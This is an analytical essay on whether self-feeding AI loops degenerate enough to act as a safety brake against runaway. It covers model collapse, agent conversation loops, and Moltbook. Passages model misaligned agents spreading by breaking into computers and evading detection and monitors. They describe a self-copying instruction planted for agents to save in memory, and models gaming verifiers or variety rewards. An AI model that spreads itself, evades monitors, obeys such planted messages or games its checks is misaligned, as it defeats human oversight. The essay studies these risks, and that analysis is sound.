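# Whether safety should rely on AI incompetence and degeneration as a brake

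## What self-feeding AI loops are and how they degenerate

In a self-feeding AI loop, an AI system's output becomes input for its own next round or for another AI system. Developers build loops on purpose when they train a model on an earlier model's text, or when they have several agents (AI systems that act through software tools) work on one another's results. Loops also form unintentionally, because machine-written text ends up on the web and then in the training data of later models.

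Researchers have long thought that such a process might feed its own growth. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces the idea to I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. But in many of the loops that people have built and watched, the output becomes repetitive, drifts off task or stops being useful. Some people find this reassuring. If loops run down by themselves, the decay acts as a brake, meaning anything that keeps a loop from growing or stops it before it does serious harm. Runaway, in which a loop grows faster than people can notice and stop it, would be unlikely.

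### Three kinds of loop

In a training loop, a model learns from the output of earlier models. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes a loop in which a model writes programs, developers retrain it on those programs, and the retrained model writes the next batch. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how each round moves the training data further from human work and closer to the model's own earlier output. Model collapse is researchers' term for the decay of successive models in a training loop. With no real data, the range of outputs shrinks in the limit to a single outcome, but a mixture of real and synthetic data is safe as long as the synthetic share in each round stays below a bound that varies with the task.

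In a conversation loop, agents read and answer each other while their weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed. Anthropic connected two instances of its model Claude Opus 4 and gave them open prompts such as "You have complete freedom". According to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, the two instances quickly began discussing consciousness and self-awareness in 90 to 100 percent of the interactions. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the conversations recalls that practically all of them then moved into spirals of gratitude, followed by something like spiritual bliss.

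Findings about training loops do not automatically apply to conversation loops, which need separate evidence. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when the weights are fixed, only the text changes from round to round, and that the mathematics of such chains does not rule out an increase in sentence diversity. The main finding about conversation loops so far is semantic collapse, a narrowing of meaning over a long exchange.

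In a task loop, an agent acts, checks the result and tries again. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, described such a system, "autoresearch", in March 2026. The agent reads the training script of a small language model, thinks of a possible improvement, changes the code and trains the model, typically for five minutes. It then checks the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it reverts the change and tries something else. VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI* reports that the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in one overnight run of 126 experiments. Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports that a longer run made 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes, which together sped up the training of a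 somewhat larger model by 11%. Kahn also notes that the agent was tuning a separate, much smaller model, so this was not yet self-improvement in Good's sense.

The validation loss is an external signal, meaning information whose correctness does not depend on the agent's own judgement. A verifier is anything that checks an output and accepts or rejects it. The test that compares the new loss with the old one is a verifier, and so is a compiler, a proof checker or a human reviewer. The two Claude instances had neither an external signal nor a verifier, so they formed a closed loop, which receives no outside information about what is true or what works.

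(Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" for any loop without human review. Autoresearch running unattended overnight would be closed in their sense, even though it tests every step against a measurement.)

The survey gives some evidence that self-improvement depends heavily on external signals. Chen and colleagues rank signals from formal verifiers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and find that higher-ranked signals go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. Self-training works in code and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer, and degrades where no such check is possible. Most of the papers behind this pattern are only months old, so it may change.

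### Degeneration and incompetence

Degeneration is the loss of variety, accuracy or direction in a loop's output over successive rounds. Incompetence is failure at a task because the system lacks the skill or reliability the task requires. Either can occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both look like an AI system not working.

About 680 of autoresearch's 700 experiments produced nothing worth keeping. The loop still did not degenerate, because reverting the code removed each failed change before the next round began. Suppose instead that a company keeps retraining a customer-service model on its own replies until every customer receives the same polite paragraph. The output has lost nearly all its variety, but the model still does its job if the paragraph explains how to reset a password and that is what the customers wanted to know.

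The distinction between incompetence and degeneration matters if either is expected to act as a brake. A more capable model is less incompetent by definition, but only evidence about loops can show whether it also degenerates less.

One form of degeneration is loss of variety, which starts with the rare outputs. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the best-known result, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, that indiscriminate training on model output makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. The loss is hard to undo. Suppose a phrase appears on average once in 1,000 sentences, and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 sentences. The chance that the sample misses the phrase is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If it does, a model that simply copied the frequencies in its sample would never produce the phrase, and neither would any of its successors, unless somebody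 added fresh data.

Drift is movement away from the starting point or from the truth, with or without narrowing. According to *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), training data may move away from the true distribution when models learn from their own or each other's output. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each and plotted the replies in an embedding space, a numerical map that places texts of similar meaning close together. When both debaters were copies of one model, the debates started in a region shared by all the models and ended in a region typical of that model, across topics. The pattern remained when neutral roles replaced those of supporter and opponent, which suggests that it comes from the model more than from the debate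 format.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) distinguish drift from narrowing by measuring how far the text has moved from its first ten rounds and how broad a range of meanings it covers within each ten-round stretch. If the breadth falls while the distance levels off, the conversation is narrowing. A conversation that only drifts to new subjects would keep moving without losing breadth.

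The remaining form is repetition. Ko and Geiping cite work by Wang and colleagues in which a model that kept paraphrasing its own text ended up alternating between two versions. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* quotes a Claude transcript that dwindles to stage directions such as "Silence" and "Perfect stillness". That conversation shows how the forms combine, since Claude's conversations with itself typically drift towards philosophy, then lose most of their vocabulary, and then become repetitive.

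When newer models talk to themselves, the conversations can end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's tests, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. For Claude Mythos Preview, one of the later models, *Section 7* of the notes reports that 55% of conversations ended in coherent "meta-loops" rather than in bliss or strings of emoji.

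### Gain

Whether a loop grows depends on its gain, the average amount of further activity that one unit of activity in the loop sets off. The unit may be a message, an idea, a successful experiment or a running copy of an agent. It helps to state which, because a loop can have a high gain in messages but a low gain in ideas.

If the gain is g, one starting event leads on average to g events in the next round, g² in the round after that, and so on. Below 1 the series has a finite sum:

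1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

At a gain of 0.9, one event therefore leads to about 10 events in all, counting itself, before the activity dies out. The total rises steeply as the gain approaches 1, reaching 100 at a gain of 0.99. At 1.1 the total grows without limit, and activity after 50 rounds is 1.1 to the power of 50, or about 117 times what it was at the start. These figures are averages. A loop with a gain of 1.1 can still die out by chance in its first few rounds, so watching one loop die does not prove that its gain was below 1.

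Turing (1950) raised the same question about machines and ideas. He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, a person injects an idea into the machine, which responds briefly and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile, where a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is small but grows until it destroys the pile if the pile is large enough. He thought most human minds are subcritical, giving back on average "less than one idea in reply", while a smallish proportion turn one idea into a whole theory. "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" he asked. He left the question open and described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument. Kong and colleagues judge that the closed conversation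 loops they tested resemble subcritical systems, though they do not rule out that future systems will be supercritical.

Other papers measure or model gain under different names. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to false claims, defining it as the expected number of further false contributions that one false claim produces as it passes between agents. Eziz (2026) found in *Fast Response or Silence* that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a comment directly under a post drew only 0.153 replies on average.

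*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) gives the most explicit treatment for safety purposes. It models a population of misaligned agents that try to add more agents, for instance by breaking into computers and starting new instances there. In each interval, an agent's attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. Over the same interval, a fraction μ of the population disappears through detection, shutdown or exhausted budgets. If the agents work independently, the gain, meaning the number of agents at the end of an interval for each agent at the start, is about 1 + κq − μ. It exceeds 1 only if q is greater than μ/κ. In an invented example where a success adds four agents and a fifth of the population disappears per interval, the critical success rate is 5%. If agents succeed 4% of the time, their incompetence acts as a brake and they die out with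 a gain of 0.96, but an improvement of two percentage points raises the gain to 1.04 and they spread.

When agents pool their work, their chance of success depends on how many of them there are, so a small group can decline while a larger group of the same agents grows. Turing's pile also goes critical because of its size. A decline in a test on a handful of agents therefore does not show that thousands would decline too. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and claim no numerical accuracy for it. It assumes that computing resources do not run short and that large populations are no easier for defenders to detect than small ones. If either assumption fails, large populations would grow more slowly than the model implies, or not at all.

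### The argument and the replies to it

With these terms the case for relying on degeneration fits into four lines:

1. Loops tend to degenerate.
2. A degenerate loop cannot run away.
3. So runaway is unlikely.
4. So safety may count on this.

A related argument is that incompetence, rather than degeneration, limits the loop, because its agents fail too often for its gain to exceed 1. This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried.

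Premise 2 is not true by definition, because gain concerns the amount of activity and degeneration concerns its content. A computer worm that sends out identical copies of itself can spread without any variety. The premise is plausible for loops that need new ideas to grow, such as automated research, but much weaker for loops that grow by copying.

Critics have three main replies. The first is that runaway needs only one loop that does not degenerate. Critics who argue this can accept premise 1 and still reject the step to line 3, because "tend to" allows exceptions. Other critics dispute premise 1 itself by appealing to selection. People copy, fund and keep running the loops that work and switch off the ones that stall. Premise 1 might therefore be false of the loops still running a year later, even if it is true of loops overall.

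Someone making the reply from progress can accept the first three lines as a description of present models but disputes line 4, which bases a policy for future models on a fact about present ones. If loops run down because models lack some skill, the brake is capability-dependent, meaning it works only while they lack that skill, and developers are working hard to give it to them.

### Three senses of "rely"

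How much damage these replies do depends on what it means for safety to "count on" degeneration.

Someone might rely on degeneration as the only protection, and leave loops without monitoring, limits or an off switch because they expect the loops to degenerate. This requires line 3 to hold for every loop that could do serious harm, for as long as anyone runs such loops, so a single credible exception is enough to defeat this approach.

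A developer might instead treat degeneration as one layer of safety among several, and tolerate exceptions as long as the other layers catch them. Suppose that degeneration stops nine in ten dangerous loops, and that monitoring would also stop nine in ten. If the two layers fail independently, one loop in a hundred gets through. But if the loops that don't degenerate are also the best at evading monitors, monitoring would add very little, and close to one in ten could get through.

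Or one might rely on it temporarily, accepting lighter precautions for now because present loops have a gain well below 1. This requires measuring the gain at the scale at which the loops will actually run, and setting a date or event after which the lighter precautions no longer apply. Crawley and Tanaka suggest one such event when they call for re-estimating the critical population size with each new model generation.

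## The case that loops fed on their own output run down

The best argument for premise 1, that loops tend to degenerate, is that degeneration comes from how a closed loop works and has little to do with the quality of present models. Each time a loop copies its own output, it loses something it cannot recover. If that is right, better models would degenerate too, and degeneration would continue to act as a brake.

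### Why copying loses variety

The simplest training loop uses a bell curve as its model, defined by its mean and its variance, which measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. In each generation, a program draws N numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old one. On average, the new variance is (1 − 1/N) times the old one. It shrinks because the program measures spread around the sample's own mean, which fits the sample slightly better than the true mean does. With N = 100, the curve loses an average of 1% of its variance per generation, so after 100 generations about 37% (0.99^100) remains on average.

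Most runs do worse than that. A few runs in which the spread happened to grow pull the average up, and the median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N when computing the variance keeps the average constant, but the median run still falls to about 36% because percentage gains and losses of equal size do not cancel. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99%.

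This argument does not depend on how capable the model is, but the rate of loss depends heavily on the sample size, N. The average variance halves in about 0.7 × N generations, which is about 69 generations for a sample of 100 and 690,000 for a sample of a million. A developer who trains a few models a year on billions of sentences will never see sampling noise collapse the whole distribution. Rare items are easier to lose, because a phrase that occurs about once per sample can vanish in one generation however large the sample is. Models also introduce errors when they fit the data, and developers often sample in ways that favour likely outputs, so a real loop can lose variety much faster than the bell curve does.

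Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 by demonstrating it in simple statistical models and language models. In their experiments, each generation's output replaced all or most of the earlier training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. They proved that for linear regression the error then stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow, whereas with replacement it grows in proportion to the number of generations. They found the same contrast in experiments with small language models. Few developers would delete their human-written data, so replacement is the less realistic assumption. Researchers have since studied how much outside data a loop needs, and the task-dependent bound on the synthetic share mentioned earlier is one answer.

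### What happens as the external share shrinks

The most general version of the case comes from Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. In each round, a share α of the training signal comes from outside the model and the rest is the model's own output. If P is the true distribution of data and Q is the model's current distribution, the next model trains on the mixture

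P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q

and tries to match it as closely as it can. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ordinary language-model training minimises. Zenil defines the external part broadly. It includes fresh human data, feedback from an environment, the results of a simulator and any output that an external verifier has passed.

Zenil argues that when α is zero, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely its distribution spreads over different outputs, falls in expectation every round. The proof relies on rare items being lost when a finite sample misses them, and it assumes the model has enough capacity to reproduce its sample exactly. Real language models leave some probability on phrases they have never seen, so their entropy may not decline as steadily as the theorem implies.

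Zenil adds an argument from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Each new model learns about the world only through its predecessor's output, so it cannot contain more information about the world than its predecessor did. He concludes that no growth in "intelligence" is possible in a closed loop. But skill can improve without new information. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, yet finding those moves takes enormous computation. A program that plays against itself can become far better at chess without learning anything new about the rules. Zenil would count the rules as an external signal, so chess does not contradict his theorem, but it does show that a very small external signal can support a great deal of improvement.

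His treatment of drift can be turned into numbers. Let m be the mean of the model's output and M the true mean. Each round,

new m = (1 − α)m + αM + noise

The middle term pulls the model back towards the truth. If the noise has variance s² per round and α stays constant, the variance V of the model's mean settles where one round's pull exactly offsets one round's noise:

V = (1 − α)²V + s², and so V = s² / (1 − (1 − α)²)

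For a loop that starts exactly on the true mean, this gives:

| External share per round | Variance after 100 rounds | Variance after 1,000 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 s² | 5.3 s² | 5.3 s² |
| 1% | 44 s² | 50 s² | 50 s² |
| 0% | 100 s² | 1,000 s² | grows without limit |

Even a small share of external signal limits how far a loop drifts from the truth. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% roughly triples the typical distance from the truth (the square root of the variance), but the limit disappears only when the share is zero. After 100 rounds, a loop with 1% external signal has typically drifted about two thirds as far as a closed one, so experimenters could hardly tell them apart in a short test.

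Zenil formalizes this difference in a theorem about when loops collapse. If the external share never falls below a fixed positive level, and the model can represent any distribution, the loop converges on the true distribution. Collapse requires the share to shrink towards zero. He argues that pooling the output of several models does not change this, because the models are still learning from their own collective output. They may lose variety more slowly but end up at a consensus that contains their shared errors. His argument about pooling is mostly verbal and less secure than the drift calculation.

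Collapse in Zenil's setting requires the external share of data to vanish, but a vanishing share does not guarantee collapse in every loop. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added a batch of synthetic data of the same size each round, the real share fell to 10% after nine additions and to 1% after 99. Zenil cites this work as a case in which the external share stays above a floor, but the share tends to zero while the error stays bounded. The better explanation is that Zenil's formula draws all the self-made data from the latest model, whereas accumulation also keeps the older data, so each new batch changes the result less than the one before.

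### Whether an autonomous system is a closed one

To draw a conclusion about runaway AI from these theorems, Zenil adds the premise that predictions of an intelligence explosion usually assume systems that need less and less outside help to improve themselves. He infers that these systems' external share must tend to zero, and that they must collapse.

The inference treats people and the environment as a single source of signal. A system can learn from the world without people, as Karpathy's autoresearch did overnight. A laboratory in which robots ran experiments and a model read the results would need no human input, and by Zenil's definition its external share could be close to 100%. He accepts that his theorems don't cover loops with an outside evaluator. It is still fair to ask anyone who predicts unlimited self-improvement where the learning signal will come from once people stop supplying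 it.

Zenil replies that outside games and formal systems the signal will not be good enough. Self-play worked for AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, because the rules of a game determine exactly who won. Language, general reasoning and the physical world have no perfect verifier. He argues that a verifier that is itself a learned model will collapse along with the rest of the system, and that a crude fixed test rewards the model for exploiting it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

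In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues tested how good a verifier has to be. They used language models that summarise news and transformers that compute the eigenvalues of matrices. Both deteriorated when they trained on unselected generated data, but using a verifier to pick out the better examples prevented this, even when the verifier made mistakes. An imperfect verifier can be useful because telling good output from bad is often easier than producing good output. This contradicts Zenil's claim if he means that the verifier must be perfect.

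Zenil has a stronger point about the long run. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi et al., 2025) found, in linear regression and small image models, that retraining on verified output brings early gains, but that the model eventually converges to the verifier's estimate of the truth. Zenil's drift formula gives the same result if one replaces the true mean M with the verifier's estimate of it. The verifier keeps the model from wandering off, but pulls it towards the verifier's errors as well as its knowledge.

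An invented example shows how early gains can reverse. Suppose a model gives correct answers 50% of the time, obvious mistakes 40% of the time and plausible mistakes 10% of the time. The verifier rejects every obvious mistake, passes every plausible one and wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten. If the next model reproduces the mix of accepted answers, it is right 82% of the time after one round. The share of plausible mistakes then grows each round, because they always pass and correct answers sometimes fail. Accuracy falls to about 64% after ten rounds and 51% after fifteen, and keeps falling. This loop does eventually run down, but for many rounds the model is much better than it was at the start, and its developers could use that time to repair the verifier. Anyone relying on degeneration therefore needs to know how long the improvement lasts.

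Zenil is also right that a learned verifier offers no protection if developers keep retraining it on the output it judges, because the verifier and the model then form one larger closed loop. A fixed verifier does not decay in this way, although the model may learn to exploit it.

Zenil's own proposal suggests that collapse depends on how a system learns. He recommends combining neural networks with a search for short programs that could have produced the data. Given 2, 4, 6 and 8, a learner that only counts frequencies can keep producing those four numbers, while one that finds the program "print even numbers" can also produce 10 and 12, and so recover part of the lost variety. Zenil claims that such a system could avoid collapse even as the share of external data tends to zero, if the process behind the data is simple enough. He offers no experiment to support this. If he is right, degeneration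 is a lasting property of closed loops that match distributions, but developers could build a closed loop that avoids it.

### Conversations that stop going anywhere

Zenil's theorems concern training loops. The most thorough evidence on conversation loops comes from Kong and colleagues, who placed three copies of a model in a shared text environment and told each that it existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could take any action it wanted. The agents spoke in random order each round. A referee model decided who received which message but added nothing to the conversation. Each agent saw the latest exchanges and older ones retrieved from its memory. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, each held three conversations of 1,000 rounds. Most other tests ran for 200 rounds, and the study covered ten models and 73 conditions.

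Kong and colleagues measured how far the text moved from the opening rounds and how broad a range of meaning each stretch of it covered. They also counted new words and compared separate conversations by the same model. To check that their measure of distance reflects meaning, they had two language models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of passages without seeing the distances. The ratings fell as the distance rose, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

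The agents kept using new words, but what they talked about changed very little. Over the last 500 rounds, the text stayed at an average distance of 0.192 from the first ten rounds, where 0 means the same meaning, and showed no reliable further movement. The first 50 rounds gave a fair indication of where a conversation would level off, with a correlation of 0.69 between predicted and actual levels.

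"Collapse" is too strong a word for part of this. The breadth score, which could range from 0.1 to 1, fell from 0.716 in the first third of a conversation to 0.696 in the last third, a drop of less than 3%. A separate word-count analysis found a larger change, with the effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch falling from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. By these measures, the conversations soon stop moving to new topics and then narrow somewhat, but they do not slide steadily towards a single repeated sentence.

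Kong and colleagues tested whether people do the same by giving groups of AI agents six questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit and comparing 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of their discussion with an equal amount of the human discussion. The human discussion moved further from its starting point (an average distance of 0.507, against 0.367 for the agents) and covered a wider range at any one time (a breadth score of 0.562, against 0.249). It broadened slightly between its early and late parts, while the agents' discussion narrowed slightly.

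However, most of the gap in breadth was already there in the first third of the discussions, so looping cannot explain much of it. The Reddit threads also had many more contributors than the three-agent groups, and adjusting for this reduced the gap from 0.313 to 0.225. Reddit users bring in news, memories and quarrels from outside the thread, whereas the models were a closed group. The comparison shows that the models' conversations were narrow by human standards, but it cannot show that people cut off from outside material would do better.

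### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. These tests are the most important part of the study for judging whether the fault is lasting, because if changing one setting could fix it, it would be a weak brake.

| Change | Effect on the range of meaning within a conversation |
|---|---|
| Random word choice (temperature) from 0 to 2 | At 2, far more different words but less movement in meaning for two models |
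| Longer replies | No reliable change |
| No long-term memory | Lower |
| More varied selection of memories | No reliable change |
| New prompts and personas, including orders not to repeat | No reliable rise; structured brainstorming lowered it for two models |
| Three different models together | No reliable change |
| Models with weakened safety training | No reliable change |
| Less sycophancy (a tendency to agree) | No reliable change |
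| Penalty on resembling recent messages | Slightly lower; no reliable change |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards variety | A jump at the start, then repeated nonsense |
| One, five or ten agents instead of three | No reliable change |
| Two other multi-agent frameworks | No reliable change |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | Brief disturbance, then a return |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of the model Phi-4 about 36-fold, mostly by turning its output into gibberish, while the output's distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Rewarding variety had a similar result. Each run repeated different strings of nonsense, so the runs differed from one another, but none was interesting. Both failures resemble the problem with crude verifiers, because the system satisfied a measure of variety without producing what the measure was supposed to track.

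Sycophancy does not explain why the conversations levelled off. Kong and colleagues reduced a Llama model's bias towards agreement by 58% by altering its internal activity, and its conversations still levelled off. So did the output of a single agent with nobody to agree with. They suggest that models favour the continuations that are already most common in the conversation. In the same Llama model, they examined induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it a more likely prediction. In 61% of the cases they studied, the continuation that had been most common before was also the model's top prediction, and this retrieval grew somewhat stronger as the conversation went on. The analysis covers one small model and does not establish the cause in the others.

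The thirteen failures do not prove that nothing works. Most conditions had three runs per model, too few to detect a moderate effect. One of the alternative frameworks, AutoGen, raised Phi-4's distance from the opening by 0.20, a large change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Each entry in the table also covers only one or a few versions of an idea that others might carry out better. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this. They also present the information-theoretic results that Zenil relies on, but only as analogies for their own findings.

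### Why random input is not a signal of correctness

The last row of the table seems to conflict with the drift formula, in which even 1% of outside signal puts a limit on the drift. Every 30 rounds, Kong and colleagues added outside passages to the agents' prompts that were unrelated to the conversation. The conversation shifted for a while and then returned to its narrow range.

Outside input can enter the formula in two places, with opposite effects. A measurement of the true mean adds to the pull αM, while a random passage adds to the noise. The random passage can move the conversation somewhere else, but it contains no information about whether the new position is better than the old one, so the agents have no reason to stay there.

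The amount of information matters less than what the information is about. If each of 20 pass-or-fail tests rules out half of the remaining candidates, together they provide 20 bits, enough to pick one program out of about a million. A random paragraph may contain thousands of bits and still not help anyone choose between two programs. Random input becomes useful when it creates variety that a verifier can select from, as in autoresearch.

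The experiment was small, with one model and three runs. The passages entered the prompts but not the agents' stored memories, so they were unlikely to have a lasting effect. Kong and colleagues did not test relevant outside information, such as news about the topic or the result of an experiment an agent had proposed. Their result is evidence against the idea that any outside input will keep a loop from running down, but it doesn't show what useful facts would do.

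### Where conversations settle

When copies of one model talk to each other, their conversations appear to settle into a region particular to that model. Ko and Geiping repeated some of their debates between such copies with three different random seeds, and the conversations returned to comparable regions.

One of their statistics is weaker evidence of separation between models than it seems. For each model, they divide the average squared distance between its final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of its own final replies. The scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and they read scores above 1 as separation. But the score cannot fall below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so two identical sets would score 2.

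A test by Kong and colleagues gives better support for model-specific regions. They trained a classifier on short conversations to recognise which of five models had written a text, then applied it to 1,000-round conversations. The classifier was right 97% of the time and did no worse near the end than at the beginning, so the models remained distinguishable even as their output narrowed.

Pairing different models made their conversations converge but did not open the loop. Ko and Geiping found that some models influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own region, and they picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily drawn towards its partners. In Kong and colleagues' mixed groups, the final distance from the opening fell within the range for single-model groups.

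The case that degeneration lasts depends more on whether loops recur than on where they end up. If a loop returns to the same region across topics and seeds, someone could predict its behavior and perhaps plan around it. But the region depends on the model and can change with a new one. Later Claude models, for example, ended in "meta-loops" rather than in bliss. A loop can also be stable without being inert, since two agents could settle into a habit of proposing the same bad plan.

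### Which loops the results describe

All this evidence concerns loops whose output is never checked against anything outside them. Kong and colleagues deliberately removed goals, roles and rewards to see what interaction does by itself. The debates had topics but no way to determine a winner. Zenil's collapse theorems assume that the external signal is zero or fades to zero. The case that such loops run down is strong, because the mathematics gives a reason to expect decay, the conversations level off in practice, and the obvious remedies mostly fail.

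But the conversations in these experiments levelled off without stopping. They ran for as many rounds as the researchers had scheduled, with all the agents still talking and still using new words. When Kong and colleagues compare them to Turing's subcritical pile, they mean that an injected idea did not set off a growing chain of further ideas. They did not measure whether activity would spread if the agents could start new conversations or launch more copies of themselves, so the results have little bearing on loops that grow by copying.

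Closed loops are also uncommon among agents that people build for work. A coding agent runs its code and reads the error message, and a research agent searches the web. Machine-written text in training data has often passed a weak check too, because people tend to post the outputs they like and discard the rest. Such loops may fail for other reasons, but neither Zenil's collapse theorems nor Kong and colleagues' conversations give grounds to expect them to. A developer can also open a closed loop in an afternoon by giving the agent a search tool or a test suite. To rely on degeneration, the developer would have to keep the loop closed and give up the tools and tests that make agents worth running.

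## The case for relying on weakness while it lasts

Developers have good reasons to open their loops to tools and tests, so any protection that degeneration gives may be temporary. Two positions allow for this. The first is that the present weakness of AI systems gives people a chance to rehearse, because they can watch things go wrong while little is at stake. The second is a philosophical argument that if a serious failure is certain, and does more harm the more powerful the system is, it is better for it to happen early.

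### What happened on Moltbook

The most discussed rehearsal in early 2026 was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January as a Reddit-style forum where only agents were supposed to post, comment and vote. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model manage its user's files, accounts and messages. Once a user told an agent to join, it checked the site at intervals and decided whether to write something. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that Schlicht built the site with his own agent and that the site claimed 1.5 million agents within five days.

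Agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, debate their own consciousness and propose a private language. Karpathy called this activity the "most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, although Platformer notes that the screenshots he quoted turned out to be fake. In *Into the mist*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the site to a Wright brothers demonstration. The site connected tens of thousands of agents, up from tens or perhaps hundreds in earlier experiments.

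The content soon deteriorated. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, first looked at the site on 31 January, a day after the earliest enthusiastic accounts, and found cryptocurrency promotion among the top posts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 51.2% of comments were exact duplicates of templates, with one text appearing 10,637 times. Posts were more varied, and 79.4% were original. The median community was active for 1.8 hours.

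Estimates of how many posts were spam differ widely. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), 64.1% of posts were related to cryptocurrency, and 50,926 showed signs of pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a token so they can sell it. *Form Without Function* (2026) covers 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days, of which 10.0% carried a spam flag. The true share probably lies between the two, because a post about cryptocurrency may not be spam and a spam flag can miss a well-written advertisement.

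Much of this apparent degeneration came from people who wanted to make money. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, with their posts timed to within a second of each other. After the site intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. If a closed loop had been degenerating by itself, dealing with four accounts would not have improved it.

### Who wrote the posts

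Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. From it they learned that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone with an agent's access key could also post in its name. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), a study of the site's first three and a half days, could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents. There was some evidence that much of it did. According to Platformer, the blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent, and it wrote much the same sort of thing as the others.

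Li tried to separate the two by timing. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, which he says is every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. For each account, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give a score well above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classifies as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he classifies as human-influenced. He also traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

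The percentages are less reliable than they look. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its expected score is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that posts less often would fall into Li's ambiguous middle group even if no human was involved. Meanwhile, a script that a person wrote to post advertisements exactly on the hour would count as autonomous.

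Li checked the timing scores against signs of promotional or instructed writing and found no association. He concludes that the two measure different kinds of human influence, but the result also means that the writing doesn't support the timing method. His main validation uses a 44-hour shutdown after the security breach. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Since owners had to log their agents in again, the first accounts to return were those whose owners were paying attention. That makes human steering more likely, but an attentive owner may still have left the writing to the agent. Li's evidence is strong enough to rule out treating the viral posts as spontaneous, but not to estimate how much of the site's activity was spontaneous.

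### How little spread from agent to agent

The risk of runaway depends more on whether the agents' activity set off further activity. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a message that asked agents to write about daily life with their humans, copy the whole message into every future post, and save this rule in memory. Seven bots posting at equal rates produced most of the copies. Some other agents complied, but there was no sign that anyone who saw only their copies passed the message on. When the seven bots stopped, the activity died out.

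The gain, measured in copies of the message, was therefore far below 1. Eziz's figure of 0.153 replies per direct comment also suggests a low gain. Li found that the characteristics of an opening post faded quickly in the replies, with a half-life of 0.72 reply levels in threads started by autonomous agents and 0.58 in threads started by people. At those rates, 38% and 30% remain after one level. He interprets this as a forgetting mechanism in AI dialogue itself.

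Some of the fading may be normal for any forum. Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents and found that attention to posts decayed over time much as it does in human communities. A thread that dies on Moltbook is evidence of an AI-specific brake only if a comparable human thread would have lasted longer.

### What became of the site

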